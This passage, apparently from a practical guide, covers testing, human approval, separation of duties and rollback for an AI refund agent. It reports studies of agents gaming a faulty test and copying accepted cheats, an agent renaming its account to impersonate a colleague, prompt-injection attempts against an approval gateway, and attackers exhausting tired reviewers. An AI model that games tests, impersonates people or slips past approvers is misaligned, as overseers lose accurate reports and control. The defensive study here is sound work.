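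A stronger model did not make up for the missing rules. It did not reduce misses with Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the stronger model had refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. As a result, false positives on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

The Claude Code checker's verdicts also varied between runs. Given the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A fixed rule needs only one test per case, but a gate that uses a language model needs several. The shop should also write down what makes a refund undeserved before it measures how often the gate is wrong. Otherwise it may spend months adjusting a threshold when the problem is that nobody has decided whether a parcel two days late earns a refund.

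### What a clean record supports

Even if the gate stops all n undeserved refund requests that a tester submits, its true miss rate may still be above zero. A short calculation gives a plausible upper limit for that rate.

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

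(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 300 clean trials support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the exact formula, which gives 299 trials for 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for medical researchers, recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the upper bound on the miss rate after n clean trials is about 4.6/n.

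The 95% means that a gate with a miss rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean trials at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. If the tester finds one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If the shop then repairs the gate, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials were run on the gate before the repair.

A small sample with no failures can be very weak evidence. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested each robot skill on 100 episodes and failed any skill that aborted even once. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes would still pass about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). One skill passed and later aborted in use.

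The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when a study reports zero adverse effects, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a check detects only a share d of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). In the airline experiment, 78% of the small model's failures were silent, so a tester who watched only for errors would have d = 0.22. For that tester, 300 apparently clean runs would give an upper bound of about 4.5% on the failure rate, compared with 1% if every failure were detected.

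Only harmful attempts count towards a bound on misses, so 300 honest refunds add nothing to it. The shop can list and test every boundary in its six fixed rules, but nobody can do that for a risk score or a language model, so the bound is most useful for those.

Kaur's main question is how much a clean record should change anyone's mind, which depends on the error rates in dispute. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates.

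Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a fraud investigator gets past a weak gate nine times in ten but a sound one only once in ten. A single failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the gate is sound by nine. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The investigator's two success rates are hard to know, and the figures here are only illustrative.

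### Repeated runs of the same tasks

A tester can reach 300 trials by writing ten dishonest refund stories and running each one 30 times. If all 300 runs are clean, the formula gives a bound of 1%. But if the gate's verdict depends almost entirely on the story, repeat runs of the same story add little information. The tester effectively has ten trials, and the exact bound for ten clean trials is 26%.

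Most cases lie in between. A common approximation from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per story and r is the correlation between runs of the same story. With 30 runs each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 77 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 4%. Writing 300 stories and running each once would be much better, though the stories may still resemble each other because of their writers' habits.

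Published results from AI companies often have this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by several developers. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted separate tasks, but with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google, in its Gemini report, allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. A "0%" reported without a count may not mean zero, because the developer may have rounded it.

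In Yang and colleagues' tests, the three agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs once the requests stated the rules. If the runs were independent trials, this would put an upper bound of 0.8% on the rate of forbidden proposals. But the runs covered only 128 tasks, each attempted by all three agents, and the tasks fell into four families, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The result is encouraging for those four kinds of work but is much weaker evidence about other kinds.

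The risk also depends on the number of attempts in real use. If a gate misses 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to harmful tasks with several steps. In its example, testers tried each step of a four-step task ten times without a success. Given those results, an agent that returns to the start after every failure could make up to 169 attempts before the risk of completing all four steps might exceed 1%, while an agent that keeps its progress could make only 10.

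### Very low failure rates

Engineers reached the limits of this approach long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, such as a flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

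They also examined whether the improvement from fixing bugs could justify a prediction. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their similar 1993 argument that, with no other grounds for confidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. They explained that the limit on the dependability that can be validated varies with the system and with how much evidence it is practical to collect. They denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although readers often credited them with one.

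The refund agent's fixed rules are much easier to test than flight software, because they make few decisions and a computer can check each one quickly. If the agent proposes 100 refunds a day and the shop will accept one wrong verdict in ten years, the tolerable error rate is 1 in 365,000. Supporting that rate takes about 1.1 million trials with no wrong verdicts, which would take about three hours at a hundredth of a second each.

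The bottleneck would then be the oracle, the independent check that decides whether each verdict was right. Littlewood and Strigini made the same observation about simulation: when tests are easy to run, the doubt moves from the number of tests to the software that runs and judges them. If the oracle wrongly accepts a particular mistake by the gate, it will still accept it after a million trials. The risk score would be harder to test, because the shop would need a million realistic stories and a reliable judgement on each.

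### Releasing a changed version

These bounds apply to one version of a system. When the shop changes its prompt or model, it must set another threshold for how much better the new version has to score before release, and that score is also uncertain.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated this decision for agents that propose changes to themselves. Each simulated campaign contained ten updates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, beneficial updates raised true performance by 0.25 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. An evaluator scored every update, but in some conditions its scores were too high.

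The naive rule takes the average improvement that the evaluator reports, subtracts a margin for sampling error, and accepts the update if at least 0.05 remains. The stricter rule also checks the evaluator. On a separate sample, a trusted reference procedure, such as a panel of human graders, scores the same work. The rule calculates how much the evaluator overstated the improvement on average, adds a margin for sampling error there too, and subtracts the total:

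- Naive: reported improvement − margin ≥ 0.05
- Stricter: reported improvement − margin − (average overstatement + its margin) ≥ 0.05

Both rules also required that a second, protected ability had not fallen by more than 0.20.

When the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25, a harmful update appeared to be an improvement of 0.15 and passed the naive rule. The naive rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The other three almost certainly contained no harmful updates, because all ten updates are beneficial in about one campaign in 1,024. The stricter rule accepted no harmful updates in any campaign.

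The naive rule failed in 2,997 campaigns whether the evaluator scored 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 cases per update, because scoring more cases reduces random error but not consistent bias. When the evaluator overstated improvements by only 0.10, harmful updates appeared to make no difference, and both rules rejected them all. The naive rule's failure therefore depends on the sizes of bias and harm that Lonkar chose for the simulation, which contained no real agent.

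The stricter rule needs larger samples to accept beneficial updates reliably. With 5,000 cases in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of them, while the naive rule accepted all of them. With 20,000 cases, the stricter rule also accepted them all. The required sample grows with each update, because every additional test is another chance for a bad update to pass by luck, and the rule compensates by requiring stronger evidence each time. In Lonkar's planning example, the first update needs about 85,000 scored cases for each measure and the hundredth about 232,000. These are cautious worst-case figures, and better statistical methods could reduce them, but even the reduced numbers would be more than most small organizations could manage.

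A shop can use the same idea on a smaller scale. Suppose a grading model rates the new version of the refund agent 6 percentage points better than the old one, and staff who regrade a random sample find that the model overstated the improvement by 4 points. The shop then has evidence of at most a 2-point gain, before allowing for sampling error.

The sample used to check the grading model has to resemble the work on which that model judges the new version. In another test, Lonkar's evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25 in the main evaluation but by only 0.05 in the sample. The stricter rule then accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. The shop would make the same mistake if its staff regraded only late deliveries, which can be judged from the dates, while the grading model scored cases involving broken vases too highly.

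## Human approval and separation of duties

When the refund agent's gate sends a refund for review, a staff member decides whether to pay it. This protects the shop only if that person is independent of the agent and notices when a refund is wrong. Accountants have long known how to arrange independence, but keeping reviewers attentive is harder, and most recent evidence on this is discouraging.

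### Dividing the work

Separation of duties means that no single person or program can both propose and authorise a consequential action. Kayhan (2024), a fraud specialist at Citigroup, explains that in payments one person (the "maker") creates the request and another (the "checker") approves it. The FDIC's *Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004), a handbook for US bank examiners, gives two reasons for involving a second person. Fraud becomes less likely, and each person's work helps to verify the other's, so the rule also catches honest mistakes.

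In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, built separation of duties into a model of computer security. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* argued that businesses care more about preventing false records than about keeping secrets, the military's main concern. In its purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A buyer who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived would need a colleague's help. The model also separates rule-making from daily work, so anyone who certifies a program as fit to change the records may not run it.

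The refund agent's duties could be divided like this:

| Duty | Who has it | Who must not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the gate's rules | Two managers together | The agent and the approvers |
| Propose a refund | The agent | The approvers |
| Approve a refund | Customer service staff | The agent and the two managers |
| Move or delete log entries | Two people with no other duty here | Everyone else |

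An approver who could also change the rules could raise the $1,000 limit, approve a $5,000 refund to a friend and then restore the limit. If the approver also had access to the log, they could remove the evidence. Tenable's *AU 9(5)*, an extract from the US government's catalogue of security controls, covers the last row of the table by requiring two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

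A shop with three employees cannot fill every role in this table. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for US federal agencies, tells managers who cannot separate duties to design another control. The shop's owner might compare the payment service's statement with the orders every week. This check would catch a wrong refund only after the money had gone, but it would be better than giving one person two accounts and treating that as separation. GAO also warns that separation cannot rule out fraud, because two employees can collude.

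If the approver sees only the AI agent's summary ("customer sent photos, damage confirmed"), the agent has in effect made both decisions without needing to bribe anyone. The approval screen should therefore take the order, the amount and the customer's messages directly from the shop's records.

### Tying an approval to one refund

If a colleague approves a $250 refund and the software stores only the word "approved", the agent could use that approval to pay $950, pay somebody else, or pay the $250 twice. The double payment could happen without malice, because an agent that receives no reply from the payment service may try again.

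He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, specified a way to prevent this and built a working version. It has four main steps:

1. After approval, the system issues a signed permission for one exact request, including its target and every parameter. The permission has an expiry time and names the version of the rules.
2. When the agent presents the permission, a gateway checks the signature, the caller and the time, and compares the request with what was approved.
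3. The gateway marks the permission as used in a shared record. It checks and marks in a single indivisible operation, so two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed.
4. The gateway checks that the rules have not changed, then sends the request with a credential that the agent never holds.

For the shop, the permission would name the order, the payee, the amount and the currency, and might expire after 24 hours. If, an hour after the approval, the managers cut the upper limit to $200, step 4 would stop the $250 payment. The permission can also name the expected version of the order. If the shop has since sent the customer a replacement, the version will have changed and the payment will fail, provided the payment software checks the version at the moment it pays.

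The agent cannot reuse a permission, even if the reply gets lost. If that happens, it has to wait until someone finds out whether the customer received the money.

He and Yu ran twelve tests, using a simulated server as the target.

| What the test attempted | Changes made to the target |
|---|---|
| An unapproved action, following instructions planted in a document | 0 |
| An action that a tool's output falsely described as approved | 0 |
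| A different target after approval | 0 |
| Different parameters after approval | 0 |
| A permission with altered contents | 0 |
| A permission meant for another gateway | 0 |
| A request with no permission | 0 |
| A request with an invalid permission | 0 |
| 32 simultaneous requests with one permission | 1 |
| A second request after the reply to the first was lost | 1 |
| Three attempts to reach the target without the gateway | 0 |
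| A harmful action that a lax policy allowed | 1 |

The first eleven results are what a designer would want. In a separate test of the shared record, exactly 82 of 6,560 competing attempts to use 82 permissions succeeded.

In the twelfth test, a valid approval allowed a bad policy to take effect. Neither an approval system nor a gate can correct a bad policy. KedgeFlow also cannot detect when two separate permissions are for the same refund, so the shop has to avoid issuing both.

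These tests are better evidence for the logic of the design than for any particular deployment. The attacker was a script, everything ran on one computer, and simple stand-ins made the approval decisions. A shop would have to repeat the tests against its payment service's test account.

### Whether approvers notice

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review an agent's actions. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

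People also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result when it announced that the classifier would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers probably performed worse than they would at work. They knew they were being evaluated, but they were not using their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The study is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands, but 13.6% is not a general rate of human detection.

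Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher rate in a different setting. People who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The session was short, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep people alert. Approval also varied by action, from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport, which many people might have welcomed.

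Sometimes the request gives the approver little chance of spotting a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

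### Tired reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth.

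Yu and colleagues checked some innocent explanations. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. They think the drop in comments reflects habit more than earned trust. This is less convincing because they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved, and better code would also attract fewer comments.

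*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens if reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of cases exceeds a set capacity. Each further case lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th case and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and varied the share that went to the reviewer.

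| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review is less safe than sending about two-thirds, because harmless cases use up the attention a reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Turan says this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no real reviewer took part. In the model, an attacker could also exploit this tiring. When 88% of routine actions went to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attacker who first submitted 50 harmless actions could get a harmful one approved 40% of the time. A fraudster could do the same to the shop with a series of genuine-looking claims for $110.

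Fewer requests may not be enough to restore attention. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and received about 11 requests instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Yan did not establish why, and some of this group joined after random assignment had ended.

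### Rare and irreversible actions

The practical response to these results is to ask for human approval less often, and only for actions where a mistake would be permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes companies moving in this direction. Microsoft has argued for escalating only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before some actions, requires active supervision for others and declines the riskiest.

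There is a reasonable case for keeping a person in these decisions. The person may know something that no classifier can detect, such as whether the user really agreed to a deletion. That question was behind most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined. People also seem to engage more with substantial decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This difference suggests that users pay attention to plans, but not that they are good at finding danger, because they may reject a plan only as a matter of taste.

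Approval also takes little time when requests are rare. If the shop receives five refund requests above $100 a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly, approval takes 50 minutes a day. Hurriedly approving every $15 refund would take more time and protect less money. For reversible actions, the shop can rely more on catching mistakes afterwards.

But none of these studies measured how often people catch a rare, well-explained and irreversible mistake, so the case rests more on argument than on data. Rarity could even make approvers worse, since someone who has never seen a bad request has had no practice spotting one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can undo the action. For the refund agent, a request to email 4,000 customers should look very different from a request to refund one of them.

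### Adding a second reviewer

If one approver misses too many harmful actions, an organization might add a second. Suppose each approver catches 13.6% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss about 75% of these actions (0.864 × 0.864), so together they catch about 25%. Under the same assumption, it would take about 15 approvers to match the classifier's 89%.

The two reviewers' misses are probably correlated, because people with the same training who read the same misleading summary tend to make the same mistake. If the correlation is 0.5, they catch only about 19% together, and if it is 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. A second approver who sees that the first has approved may also take less care.

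Anthropic published enough figures to check this for a person and the classifier:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people's misses were unrelated to the classifier's, people would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They blocked six, and chance alone would rarely produce so few. Adding a person therefore raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, instead of the 90.5% expected if the misses were unrelated. Human review was less effective on the commands the classifier missed, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

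### One AI checking another

A second AI system would be cheaper than a second person and would not get tired. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents respond to each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault.

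When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between 7% and 94% came from the instructions. Teams were also told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and this instruction alone led 44% of single agents to cheat. In a later experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

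Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The older gpt-4.1 was also strongly affected, rising from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an organization should not assume that one company's agents will always avoid copying cheats.

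Although gpt-5.6-luna cheated readily, it was also a good reviewer. When Vaid had a separate copy of the model read each submission and accept or reject it, the copy approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated. One AI can catch another's cheating, at least in short programs where the cheat is visible, but rejecting a cheat does not stop other agents from learning it. Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected code would have helped.

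The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% cheated if the record already showed it as accepted.

A Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on mathematical proofs had a similar problem. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 24% of the agents reported the cheating and 62% never noticed it. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones and copied the method. Vaid notes that the agents that reported the cheating could not stop it.

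For the refund agent, a checking model should receive the order, the customer's messages and the rules, but not the agent's arguments or a list of similar refunds the shop has paid. If the checking model refuses, the payment must stop. A different company's model may help, but the shop can find out only by giving both models the same test cases and counting how often they miss the same ones. Vaid studied only programming tasks, so the size of any such effect on refunds is unknown.

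### Evidence that approval works

The shop first needs to know how accurate its approvers have to be. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests for $80, sending the doubtful ones for review reduced the total cost to $1,320, assuming staff were always right. The 160 reviewed requests included 34 undeserved ones. If staff caught only 13.6% of those, the shop would pay the other 29 or so, and the total cost would rise to about $3,670, more than under any of the three simple thresholds. Review costs less than the best of those thresholds, at $2,200, only if staff catch at least 68% of the undeserved requests.

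To measure the real rate, the shop can add seeded requests, which are invented cases with known right answers, to the normal queue. Somebody who does not approve refunds writes them, for example by attaching a photograph of a different vase. They are filed under test orders, so no money moves if an approver accepts one. Some should be valid requests, since an approver who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

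The shop should record how many cases the approver had already handled that day. Sixty undeserved test requests might produce these results:

| Cases already handled that day | Seeded requests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| 20 or more | 30 | 20 (67%) |

Overall, staff caught 80% (95% confidence interval about 68% to 88%), which just reaches the required level. But the rate dropped a lot after 20 cases, so the shop would do better to limit each approver to 20 a day. Staff who know about the tests may pay more attention, which is welcome, but the measured rate then applies only while the testing continues.

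An approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers are making the right decisions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which would be the right rate if 97% of the requests were harmless. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and flagging long runs of approvals by one person for a second look. Rotation also makes collusion harder, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, an extract from the US government's catalogue of controls.

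Separation of duties needs its own evidence, which comes from access reviews. Every few months, a reviewer lists each account and token that can change the gate's rules, approve a refund, call the payment service or delete log entries, and checks that none combines duties that should be separate. The reviewer should also try the forbidden combinations, such as submitting an approval with the agent's credentials or changing a limit from an approver's account. Reading the list would not have protected PocketOS, where everybody believed that the token only managed web domains, so somebody would have had to try deleting a test volume with it.

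## How a system undoes what it has done

Some wrong actions will get past both the gate and the approvers, and some correct ones will fail halfway. The shop then needs a rollback, which means returning the system to an acceptable earlier state. With an AI agent, three different things may need restoring:

- the agent's configuration, meaning its model, prompt, tools and rules
- its memory and pending work, such as notes on a customer or a refund awaiting approval
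- its external effects, which are the changes it has made outside itself, such as payments, messages and database entries

The shop controls the first two and can usually restore them from a copy. External effects are harder to undo because they partly depend on other people. Lonkar points out that restoring an old configuration does not undo irreversible actions. If a new prompt makes the refund agent overpay 40 customers, restoring the old prompt prevents further overpayments but does not recover the money already overpaid.

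In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often restoring an agent's own state would be enough. They examined 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. Going back to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A language model classified the runs, so the counts are approximate. Research questions involve few payments or other outside changes, so restoring the agent's state might help even less often with a system like the shop's.

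They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Restoring a configuration can make a failure worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission against a large stockbroker, describes such a case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

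In July 2012 Knight was updating the program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody noticed that the eighth didn't have it.

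On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. But Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders.

Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions.

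The staff had restored the old code but not the old meaning of the flag. The refund agent could fail the same way. Suppose the shop changes its refund tool to take cents instead of dollars and updates the prompt to match. If somebody later restores only the old tool, the agent will still send "100" for a $1 refund, the tool will issue $100, and the gate will allow it. The shop should save the model, prompt, tools and rules as one tested version and restore them together.

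The SEC also found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have limited the loss even before anyone understood the fault. The equivalent for the refund agent is to block all payments before looking for the cause. Restoring Knight's code, even perfectly, would not have cancelled the trades it had already made.

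### Which effects can be undone

An effect is reversible if the shop can put things back as they were, compensable if a new action can offset it, and irreversible if neither is possible.

| What the refund agent did | Class | How the shop can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an unnecessary ticket | Reversible | Delete the ticket |
| Queued a refund but has not sent it | Reversible | Remove it from the queue |
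| Paid $80 to the wrong customer | Compensable | Ask for the money back |
| Told a customer the wrong delivery date | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Sent a customer somebody else's address | Irreversible | Warn the person affected |

The last two effects come from the same message tool, so the class can depend on how the agent uses a tool as well as on the tool itself.

Compensation rarely restores the exact earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer returning goods. The original sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. Somebody has to decide whether to cancel the order, whether to keep the customer on the list, and whether to give a full refund or store credit. The database should be consistent afterwards, but it may still show effects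 of the sale.

An action's class should influence which gate it meets, because the class changes the cost of a mistake. The earlier threshold assumed that the shop lost the whole $80 on an undeserved refund. If staff instead notice every such refund, spend $5 trying to reclaim it, and succeed 60% of the time, the average loss falls to $5 + 0.4 × $80 = $37. If blocking an honest customer still costs $20, the gate should block at a score of 20 / (20 + 37), or 35%, instead of 20%.

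This is also why human approval is best kept for irreversible actions, while a fixed rule and a later check may be enough for reversible ones. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, recommends taking irreversible steps only after all critical checks have succeeded.

A delay can sometimes move an action into a safer class. If the shop holds every outgoing message for ten minutes, staff or software can still delete one that contains the wrong address. Railway's 48-hour wait does the same for deletions. The delay helps only if somebody checks during it, and customers also wait longer for correct messages.

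### Snapshots, logs and sagas

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring a snapshot works well for configuration and reasonably well for memory, although it loses everything that happened since and cannot restore a bank balance at another company.

A write-ahead log records some of what happens between snapshots. Before the agent's software sends the $80 refund, it writes "about to refund $80" to permanent storage, and after the reply arrives it adds "paid". If the software crashes in between, the log has only the first entry, which shows that the outcome is unknown. If the software wrote only after paying, a crash at the same moment would leave no record of the refund in the log.

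Databases also use logs to restore old values after a failed transaction, which is a group of changes that should either all happen or all have no effect. Korth and colleagues explain that if a second transaction has already used a value from the first, undoing the first means undoing the second as well, and perhaps a third that relied on the second. One solution is to stop other transactions from reading unfinished work, but that becomes impractical when a transaction lasts for hours.

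Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other work can happen between the steps. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the completed steps. The compensating transactions normally run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

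A refund could be a saga with four steps:

1. Reserve $80 of the daily total.
2. Mark the order "refund in progress".
3. Pay the customer $80.
4. Send a confirmation.

If the payment service definitely rejects step 3, the software removes the mark from the order and then releases the $80. If step 4 fails, the software resends the confirmation, since reclaiming the refund would make no sense. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls a step like the payment the pivot. Until the pivot succeeds, the system can compensate for earlier steps and stop, but afterward it has to complete the remaining steps, so each of them must be safe to repeat.

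### Robust Agent Compensation

The programmer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can write the whole sequence beforehand. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, deal with this by building the rollback from a log of what the agent did:

1. Before each tool call, RAC records the tool and its inputs as "pending".
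2. It runs the call. If the call succeeds, RAC saves the result and changes the record to "completed".
3. If the call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
4. If that does not work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
5. If there is no working alternative, RAC goes back through the log and compensates for the completed calls, starting with those that depend on others.
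6. It gives the agent a report of what happened, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

For example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot book a car. RAC cancels the hotel and then the flight, taking the reference number for each cancellation from the saved booking.

RAC must identify which tool undoes which. A developer can specify the pairs, or a tool's maker can include them in its description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to choose them. Perera and colleagues describe RAC as deterministic, which is true of the recovery procedure but not of every choice within it. In most of their experiments, a language model chose the compensating tools and their inputs. The shop has only four tools, so it would do better to specify the pairs itself.

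If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a "print" command, which has no "unprint". Raising an error for every such action would interfere with normal work. But the refund agent's message tool has no "unsend" either, so RAC could roll back a failed refund, report success, and leave the customer with a message promising the money. The shop should label each tool as harmless, compensable or irreversible, so that software can ignore a missing compensating tool for harmless actions and flag it for the others.

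If a compensation itself fails, RAC stops the rollback and reports the error to the user. In the travel example, if the hotel's cancellation service is down, RAC stops before cancelling the flight. This is safer than falsely reporting that the rollback finished, but the customer may have to cancel two bookings instead of one.

Korth and colleagues took the stricter view that a compensation must finish once it has started. No software can guarantee that when another company has to cooperate. In its guide to compensation, Microsoft more practically recommends recording the rollback's progress so that it can resume where it failed, and making every step safe to repeat. If retries keep failing, the system should alert a person and explain what went wrong, so that the person can call the other company.

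### An $80 refund with a lost reply

Suppose the refund agent tries to refund $80 of a $200 order. The payment service pays the customer, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the shop. The agent receives only a timeout, which looks the same whether or not the customer was paid, and it tries again.

| Protection | What happens next | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|
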